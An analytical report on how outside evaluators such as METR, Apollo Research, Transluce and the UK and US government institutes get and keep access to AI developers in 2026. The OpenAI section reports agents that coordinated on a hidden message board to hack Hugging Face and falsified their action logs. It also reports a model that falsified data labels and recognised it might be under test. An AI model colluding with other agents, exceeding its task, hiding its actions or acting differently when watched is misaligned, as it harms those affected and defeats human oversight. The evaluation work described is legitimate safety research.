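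This is much less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. A model that can't do much damage is safe even if it is misaligned and badly supervised, but that protection weakens as models become more capable. If Anthropic's methods might also miss a higher risk, another "low" rating in its next report would be weak evidence that the risk hadn't risen.

METR's review was fairly light, and METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. In the two earlier reviews of sabotage risk, METR had found that the redactions did little to distort the public's understanding. This time, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

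Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic's decision to let a damaging review through is probably the best single piece of evidence that it tolerates criticism of its safety work. However, Anthropic did not release the examples that METR found troubling, so the public cannot judge them.

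### Amodei's pledge and the new arrangement

By then, Anthropic had agreed to give METR far more access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he urged the industry to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei proposed that each leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to the proposal immediately, whatever its rivals did.

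The arrangement followed on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had begun to receive access close to that of the company's own risk assessment team, and compared them to resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied equipment and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

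It is unclear whether the agreement has a fixed length or who can end it. Those terms matter to an evaluator deciding whether to publish harsh criticism, and Anthropic's public promises do not settle them. Amodei pledged access for a team "such as" METR. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic could replace METR with another evaluator and still keep both promises. Unless the contract guarantees a minimum term or a notice period, METR has to assume that it could be replaced.

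METR published two results of its deeper access on November 5. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the confidential information.

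METR challenged Anthropic more directly in the accompanying document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related discrepancy that METR found. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only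 someone who had read both versions and was free to compare them in public could have pointed this out.

METR published its review under the old terms without redactions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. Redactions removed most of METR's best evidence under the better terms, probably because METR had seen many more secrets by November. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to how well a developer takes criticism.

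### Why criticism did not cost METR its access

Perhaps Anthropic values credible critics. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's long reply in October to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company's conduct. Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism "basically every day". An executive can easily say this, but Anthropic also gave up its veto over METR's reports and offered METR better terms than it offered its other evaluators, which is stronger evidence. Amodei also described a strategy of raising standards across the industry by example, and an evaluator that nobody believed would do little to help with that. But Anthropic may have favoured METR for its expertise and tolerated the criticism in order to get it.

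A less flattering possibility is that METR's overall conclusion was always acceptable to Anthropic. After each of the five reviews, the company could accurately say that METR agreed the risk was low. METR's pages of objections to the method make that agreement more convincing, since they suggest that METR was willing to disagree. A developer interested only in its reputation might gladly accept the objections to get the agreement.

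Anthropic was also under public scrutiny. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access for the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so a company that excluded METR would have compared badly with its competitors. On September 30 METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). By late October, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic had filed to go public, which would have made it an awkward time to fall out with a well-known safety evaluator. This scrutiny can't explain everything, because Anthropic opened its first report to METR a year earlier and Amodei made his pledge before the testimony. But the large increase in access came while politicians and the press were paying close attention to incidents involving AI agents.

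All of these motives could have been at work together. They lead to different expectations in two situations that would help to separate them:

| If Anthropic kept METR mainly because | and METR publicly opposed a release | and public attention faded |
|---|---|---|
| it values credible critics | access would continue | access would continue |
| METR's verdicts were favourable | access would shrink | access would continue while the verdicts stayed favourable |
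| competitors and government were watching | access would continue while they watched | access would shrink, or its terms would worsen |

METR does not seem to have ever publicly told Anthropic to stop a release, judging by its list of updates up to November 5, though it could have done so privately. The reviews were also badly timed for such a demand, since they mostly dealt with models that Anthropic was already using or selling. METR did evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and demanding a delay at that stage would test Anthropic's tolerance much more than criticizing the company's reasoning.

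Internal messages in which Anthropic's managers discussed how to respond to the October review would also help, and would be more informative than any public statement. So would the experience of smaller evaluators, because few people would notice if Anthropic excluded them. If Anthropic kept working with a little-known evaluator that had reached an unwelcome verdict, it would be hard to explain that by favourable findings or public attention.

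Five reviews are too few to show that the risk of losing access was low. Four came out early enough for METR to publish further work with Anthropic afterwards. Suppose each of those four carried the same independent risk of ending the relationship. If that risk were 50%, the relationship would have had only a one in 16 chance of lasting through all four, so a risk that high is unlikely. The chance would have been 41% if the risk were 20%, and 81% if it were 5%, and four reviews are too few to distinguish well between those two. The difference matters to an evaluator because, for the published caveat in the earlier invented example, the rule requires 15% confidence if the added risk to access is 5%, and 60% confidence if it is 20%.

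### Too close, too small and easy to remove

Gyges argued in September, a month before the arrangement began, that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR was not independent enough and had too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had.

Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some of those companies' staff. Under auditing rules, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it applied the same standard. There are older professional connections too. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the 2025 report by Bowman and colleagues, had jointly led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker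 that in 2022 recommended about $1.5 million for ARC, the nonprofit to which METR's team then belonged.

METR's many criticisms are only a partial defence of its reviews, because a reviewer with friends at the company might find fault with 20 details and still be reluctant to reject the conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion all five times, which is what one would expect from a friendly reviewer, but also from a strict one if the models really did pose little risk.

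A better reply is that METR gave reasons its critics can hold it to. In October 2026 it said that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough. An evaluator that wanted to protect its friends would have done better to praise the safeguards, because outsiders can track capabilities fairly well once models are on sale. If the models become much more capable, the safeguards stay much the same and METR still calls the risk low, critics can use its own argument against it.

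METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so money is less of an obstacle to its growth than it was. But six people still can't follow everything that happens inside a large developer. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would help with the evaluators' closeness to Anthropic as well as their small number, because a second team with no friends at the company could run them again.

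Gyges's point about removal is the hardest to answer. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Its defenders would say that its job is only to investigate and publish its findings, and that removing it would alarm the public. That describes METR's work reasonably well, but it falls short of Amodei's promise that evaluators would "verify adherence" to safety commitments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers such language premature for any evaluator. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, so that safety standards do not depend on judgements nobody else can inspect.

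The November redactions, by contrast, made readers more dependent on METR's judgement. The more of METR's evidence Anthropic removes, the more it matters whether METR's friendships or fear of losing its role could affect that judgement. Anthropic could reduce this dependence and still protect its commercial secrets by agreeing in advance to a date when METR may publish the evidence, set late enough that it would no longer help a competitor.

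## OpenAI and its outside assessors from August to December 2026

OpenAI also let outside critics publish in 2026, but its relations with them were rougher than Anthropic's. In August METR published an embarrassing investigation of OpenAI's agents. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their contact with METR. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, but the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. By early December one of the four, Apollo Research, was objecting in public.

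### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI platform. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account.

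METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They found one another on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 then joined the attack, although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their actions.

OpenAI had controlled most of the conditions. Under the agreement of July 29, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher would spend two days on OpenAI's premises and answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already suggested for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It also chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records METR reviewed came from July 7 or later.

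The agreement excluded some of the questions that mattered most to the public. METR could not examine whether the episode was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. It also could not study the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

METR had secured at the outset the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. METR also wrote a sentence at the top of the report saying that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused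 to let METR describe the omission, METR could have changed that sentence to warn readers.

OpenAI twice gave METR more access after METR's drafts raised concerns about the data. The first draft questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited the team back for two more days. The second noted that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back again and supplied a fuller set. METR ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI may have wanted an accurate report, but it also knew that METR would publish any remaining limitations.

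Even with the extra visits, the team had six days, too little time for people to read all the records, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Most of this work went to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, pointed to a footnote in which METR describes an analysis agent that failed to make clear that one agent's conduct was malicious. METR found no evidence that the analysis agent had understated this on purpose, but a longer stay would have let people check more of the transcripts themselves.

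### Restraint to protect other evaluators' access

METR admitted in another footnote that concern about future access had affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. It had made a similar admission about the Frontier Risk Report in May. This time, as well as its own need for good relations with companies, it cited a worry that a punishing report would discourage developers from bringing in any outsiders after the next serious incident. It stood by its substantive claims.

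In the rule for choosing, A is the harm that the evaluator could help avert at later releases. METR also counted the harm that other evaluators could help avert, at every developer that might be watching. This reasoning is generous, but it raises A and so gives an evaluator more reason to stay silent than if it considered only its own work. It also has no clear limit, since almost any criticism might put off some company. An evaluator that accepts this argument needs to set a limit, such as a list of facts that it will publish whatever the effect on other companies.

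METR disclosed the restrictions on its work in a neutral tone and thanked OpenAI for its openness. Others were much less polite about the restrictions. US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on September 9, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit. Blumenthal (2026) asked why the company had provided data for such a limited period and whether it had refused any of METR's or Redwood's requests. He also asked whether the investigators had received data about nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had since found on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill.

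An evaluator can therefore prompt others to criticize restrictions without doing so itself. If it publishes the dates, questions and exclusions, a senator with no access to lose can call them inadequate. This is probably less risky for the evaluator than criticizing them publicly itself, but it works only if outsiders notice the restrictions and understand why they matter.

### Why OpenAI could afford to invite METR back

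METR kept its access after the August report. By mid-November OpenAI had worked with METR on a stress test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, and had chosen METR for one of the new pilots. This offers some reassurance to evaluators who worry about retaliation.

However, METR's report was much harder on OpenAI's models than on its managers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found almost no verbatim model reasoning in OpenAI's own account and considered METR's far more revealing. Yet he learned from OpenAI's account that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board several times, starting by late May. The team had neither stopped the work nor told senior staff. METR could not have assessed those decisions, because they fell outside the dates and the seven questions its review covered. By inviting METR back, OpenAI showed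 that it could tolerate a vivid account of what its agents did, though an outside report that blamed its executives would have been a harder test.

Redwood's experience is more ambiguous. Blumenthal's letter notes that researchers OpenAI had relied on for the investigation were soon warning in public about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. They thought changes to how Astra reasons could make a similar investigation harder in future. Redwood was not among the four organisations OpenAI picked in November. It may not have wanted a place, and its researcher had worked on the August report as a contractor to METR, so its absence is weak evidence of retaliation.

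Apollo Research had also published an awkward caveat about Astra and was chosen anyway. Its paper *A Science of Scheming* records that Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI could have advertised as a great improvement. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

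### Altman's promise and the October dismissals

On September 12, nine days after Astra's release, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field and Anthropic had announced a similar programme. Altman was matching a competitor when OpenAI needed to look open, and he didn't define "employee-like access". An ordinary employee can approach a colleague without asking permission, read internal discussions and look into anything surprising, so evaluators could reasonably expect something similar.

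OpenAI soon began to add conditions. On September 22 it set out four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle would give the company time to fix problems before assessors published them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, because attackers would otherwise learn where to look. It is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's alignment tests are weak, which the public might want to know before the next model comes out.

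On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

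Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule by sending a document through the wrong channel. A company can also enforce a rule only against employees it finds troublesome. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three sent to METR, whether a manager had approved it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff it did not find troublesome.

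For METR, the effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues more broadly that the firings show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he sees many such cases but is hardly neutral. His conclusion depends on disputed facts, but the researchers' fear does not. Even if OpenAI's decision was entirely proper, an employee who hears that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute about METR has a reason to avoid METR.

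Employees might also have noticed that Blumenthal's letter, a month before the dismissals, cited one of Korbak's public posts as its source for OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was "less monitorable". The citation is not evidence that the post contributed to Korbak's dismissal, but a nervous colleague could easily suspect that it did and decide to post less.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation against staff who do so. OpenAI says the policy also makes clear that employees may report to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Attorney General of California and two federal labour agencies. METR is a private nonprofit, so an employee who takes a concern to METR can't count on the protection the policy describes for reports to government.

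An evaluator can lose a lot of information this way even if its contract and formal access don't change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five employees know about a serious problem and each has an independent 40% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has a 92% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them (1 − 0.6⁵). If a dismissal frightens the employees so much that each has only a 10% chance of speaking, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the problem falls to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The evaluator might not notice the loss, because it would still get prompt answers to the questions it knew to ask.

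### The four pilots

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the signals inside AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows all four to publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It may set its own priorities within that run, and it has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will help OpenAI watch and debug training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will publish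 some of what it learns.

Apollo has the most ambitious task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that it is supposed to assess:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such subversion;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

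The table compares the main terms. A dash marks a term that is unclear.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Staff | Six | – | – | – |
| Scope | Covert subversion in training, tests and internal use | Misalignment in one large training run; monitoring to follow | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
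| Payment from OpenAI | – | None, under METR's standing policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
| Who approves staff | – | – | OpenAI | – |
| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Publication delay | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
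| Internal-only models | Access to selected unreleased models | Access to versions saved during the run | Access to at least one, but no published results | – |
| Escalation route | – | – | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board safety committee | – |

Under Transluce's terms, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including any problems found in the internal-only model. The public will get a version that covers only released models. If OpenAI never releases the internal model, outsiders may never hear about its problems, although Apollo and others have argued that some of the worst risks begin with internal use.

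The timing of the pilot also puts pressure on Transluce. A six-week pilot starting in early December ends in mid-January, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its conclusions at about the same time as it negotiates for that access. Even without a threat from OpenAI, Transluce's staff can see that a harsh report could make the negotiation more difficult. Guaranteeing the second assessment by contract before the pilot began would have removed this problem.

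Several people and groups immediately said that the pilots did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce had already written, three days before OpenAI's announcement, that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since no one had forced OpenAI to offer them, and thought it had chosen good evaluators. But he noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

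OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described the access as "deep" and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. A spokesperson added that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Starting small may be sensible for a company that has never let outsiders into its research systems, but OpenAI could have described the pilots as a first step towards what Altman had promised, which would have let anyone measure its progress.

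### What employees tell assessors

Apollo accepted a restriction called the attestation rule, under which it may publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that OpenAI switched off one of its monitors for a week during training. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, report it without an attestation, subject to redaction. If Apollo could not see those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers that it had requested an attestation and not received one, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

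The rule has advantages. Employees misremember things, speak loosely or know only part of a story, so a company could fairly complain if an assessor published a casual remark as a finding. A formal attestation also commits the company, so OpenAI could not blame a false one on an employee's confusion. METR had relied on less formal assurances in 2025, when it accepted OpenAI's statements about Codex-Max without verifying them.

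A request for attestation can expose the source. When Apollo asks about a week without monitoring, OpenAI learns that someone has mentioned it, and perhaps only three people knew. The other restrictions on Apollo make the source easier to guess. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

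Three safety researchers had just lost their jobs in a dispute about contact with an evaluator, which made these rules harder to accept. A cautious engineer might therefore tell Apollo only what OpenAI would be happy to confirm. Apollo could reduce the risk of exposing a source by asking for attestations in batches that mix the sensitive question with routine ones, or by asking for whole categories of records at the start so that no request pointed to a particular tip. OpenAI could help by promising not to try to identify sources. None of these measures would fully protect someone who was the only person to know a fact.

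Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to say publicly what OpenAI refused and how that affected their work. Transluce will also document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The right to report refusals gives OpenAI more reason to avoid them, because they will be published. But readers learn only that something is missing. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined four attestations, the reason could be four trivial disagreements or one scandal, and Apollo might not be able to say which.

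### Apollo's objection in December

On September 29, seven weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research argued publicly that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's. It agreed to the pilot anyway, but said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

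By December 4 the disagreement had become much sharper. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said he was disappointed by what he saw as an "attempt to influence decision making" before the two sides had finished their talks. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

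Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, which argued that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, and too little for Apollo to judge the four claims. The announcement had itself promised less than Altman pledged.

Nightingale seems right on that last point, if Meinke described the offer accurately. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether the rest did. They would also contain nothing about how models behaved when OpenAI's staff used them. Apollo could hardly begin to assess the third of its four claims. METR's first assessment also covers only one training run, but METR is asking a question about that run, so its access fits its task.

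OpenAI could argue, as Chen's word "initial" suggests, that it planned to start with a narrow offer and widen it. The November announcement makes this less convincing, because OpenAI said there that the first stage of Apollo's work would include selected public and unreleased models, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. "Selected" leaves the company a lot of discretion, but a reader would still expect more than one model. OpenAI may have had security reasons for moving more slowly than it had announced, but it could have said so without revealing any secrets.

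Chen had a better argument about timing, which was that negotiators often concede more easily in private, and a company that gives in to a public complaint may expect the next assessor to complain publicly too. But Apollo had only four months. If it waited until the talks ended, much of the pilot might be over, and any objection would come too late to improve the work.

### What protected Apollo and what it could lose

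Apollo's contract gave it some protection. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Meinke's complaint was about those conditions and limits, and he did not need to reveal anything about a model to make it. It is unclear whether the agreement covers remarks made during a negotiation as well as those in a finished report. Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI had not expected Apollo to use the right so soon.

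OpenAI's November announcement had also listed what Apollo would receive, so Nightingale could compare the list with the offer and reach its own view. Without the announcement, Meinke would have been describing a private disagreement about scope that few outsiders could have judged. An evaluator that expects trouble should therefore try to get the developer to publish the terms before work starts, even if it can't improve them.

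The other three assessors helped Apollo because outsiders could compare its treatment with theirs, and because they would have been working at OpenAI if it had expelled Apollo. But they also made Apollo easier for OpenAI to lose, since the company could still have pointed to three outside organisations. The political situation probably favoured Apollo. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting third parties such as Apollo, and that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. A public break with Apollo would have damaged that argument.

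Apollo also had less to lose from this pilot than it first appears, because narrow access is worth little. Suppose that full access would give it a 60% chance of finding a serious problem, and the narrow version 10%. Suppose too that a public objection raises the chance of getting full access by 30 percentage points and the chance of losing the pilot by 20. These figures are invented, and they measure only the expected number of problems found:

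gain = 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.15

loss = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

On these assumptions Apollo should object. By offering so little, OpenAI would have reduced its own power to keep Apollo quiet.

The calculation changes if OpenAI might also stop sending Apollo new models for routine testing before release. If each of those tests has the same 10% chance of finding a serious problem, and seven are at stake, the loss becomes 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and Apollo should keep quiet. Seven is realistic, because Apollo's list of assessments includes six OpenAI models from the twelve months before the dispute. OpenAI also accounts for 13 of the 18 entries since August 2024, so Apollo was risking its main source of unreleased models as well as a four-month project.

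Apollo does have other developers to work with, since it assessed a Meta model in May and a Google model in October. But in February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and no later Anthropic model appears on its list. Anthropic may have reacted badly to this, but Apollo may equally have decided that such short tests were no longer worthwhile, or Anthropic may have preferred to spend its effort on METR. Only the first explanation should make an evaluator in Apollo's position more cautious about offending OpenAI.

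Faisal reported on December 5 that Apollo and OpenAI were still talking. If OpenAI widens the scope, other evaluators will have good reason to complain early and in public. If it refuses, Apollo could finish the pilot and publish a report consisting mostly of caveats. OpenAI could still tell legislators that Apollo's staff had worked inside the company for four months. Apollo could prevent that by leaving, but it would then depend on the public remembering why it left.

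## Government institutes that test by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, but neither can order a company to hand one over. Some companies have shared models with AISI late or not at all, and outsiders have usually pointed this out before the institute did.

### What each institute can demand

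AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament has given it no power to demand a model, delay a release or make a company answer its questions. The institute's stated mission is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI. When it first explained its methods, in February 2024, it said it was not a regulator and that its tests were not meant to designate any system as safe.

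CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also tests by agreement. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* summarises the new terms, which cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which implies that they may also refuse.

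CAISI cannot require developers to give it access to a model, but other parts of the US government, including its parent department, can keep a model off the market. In June 2026, Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them because a directive from President Trump barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the administration allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 two weeks later. At the administration's request, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved.

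An executive order that Trump signed the same month set up a separate, voluntary scheme for vetting models for up to 30 days before release. The White House settled the details in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a company had kept to the scheme.

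The table shows how the two institutes stood in late 2026.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Power to require a model | None | None |
| Arrangements with developers | Voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI; a research memorandum with Google DeepMind; a partnership with Microsoft | Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
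| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Published evaluations | Frequent | Stopped by August 2026 |

### The Bletchley pledges and the delays of 2024

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded AISI in November 2023, the month he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. British government press releases said companies had agreed at the summit to let the institute test models before release. However, the statement from the session on safety testing contained no specific commitment by any company to hand over a model, so the companies could reasonably deny having made the promise the government was relying on.

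In February 2024 the institute announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. Two months later the news site Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not giving it early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

AISI does not seem to have complained in public. Its summary of its May 2024 progress report is a list of achievements, including a free testing platform, an office in San Francisco and a technical team of more than 30 researchers. It published its first technical results on the same day, identifying the models only by colours. The institute announced that early testing had started, but not that companies were holding it up.

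Avoiding public criticism may have helped Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) gain access to models. In November 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. But the companies had also faced bad publicity, and two of them had signed agreements with the US government in August, so it is unclear how much AISI's silence contributed.

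Companies made a more explicit promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, saying they would consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Britain's AISI is not part of an American developer's home government, and it is not clearly an independent evaluator. On one reading, the developer promised to consider AISI's evaluations only if the US government deemed AISI appropriate.

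### When Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took more than a month to publish a detailed account of its safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to state which government bodies and other outsiders tested each model, and exactly when.

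Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that AISI was among the outside testers of its models, including Gemini 2.5, but it did not say when AISI had tested them. Time magazine reported that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 only after its release.

AISI could have settled the matter by giving a date, but its list of posts from that spring and summer doesn't mention the dispute. AISI may have been bound by confidentiality, ministers may have preferred to deal with Google privately, or the institute may not have wanted to embarrass a company it hoped to work with more closely. In December 2025 it announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

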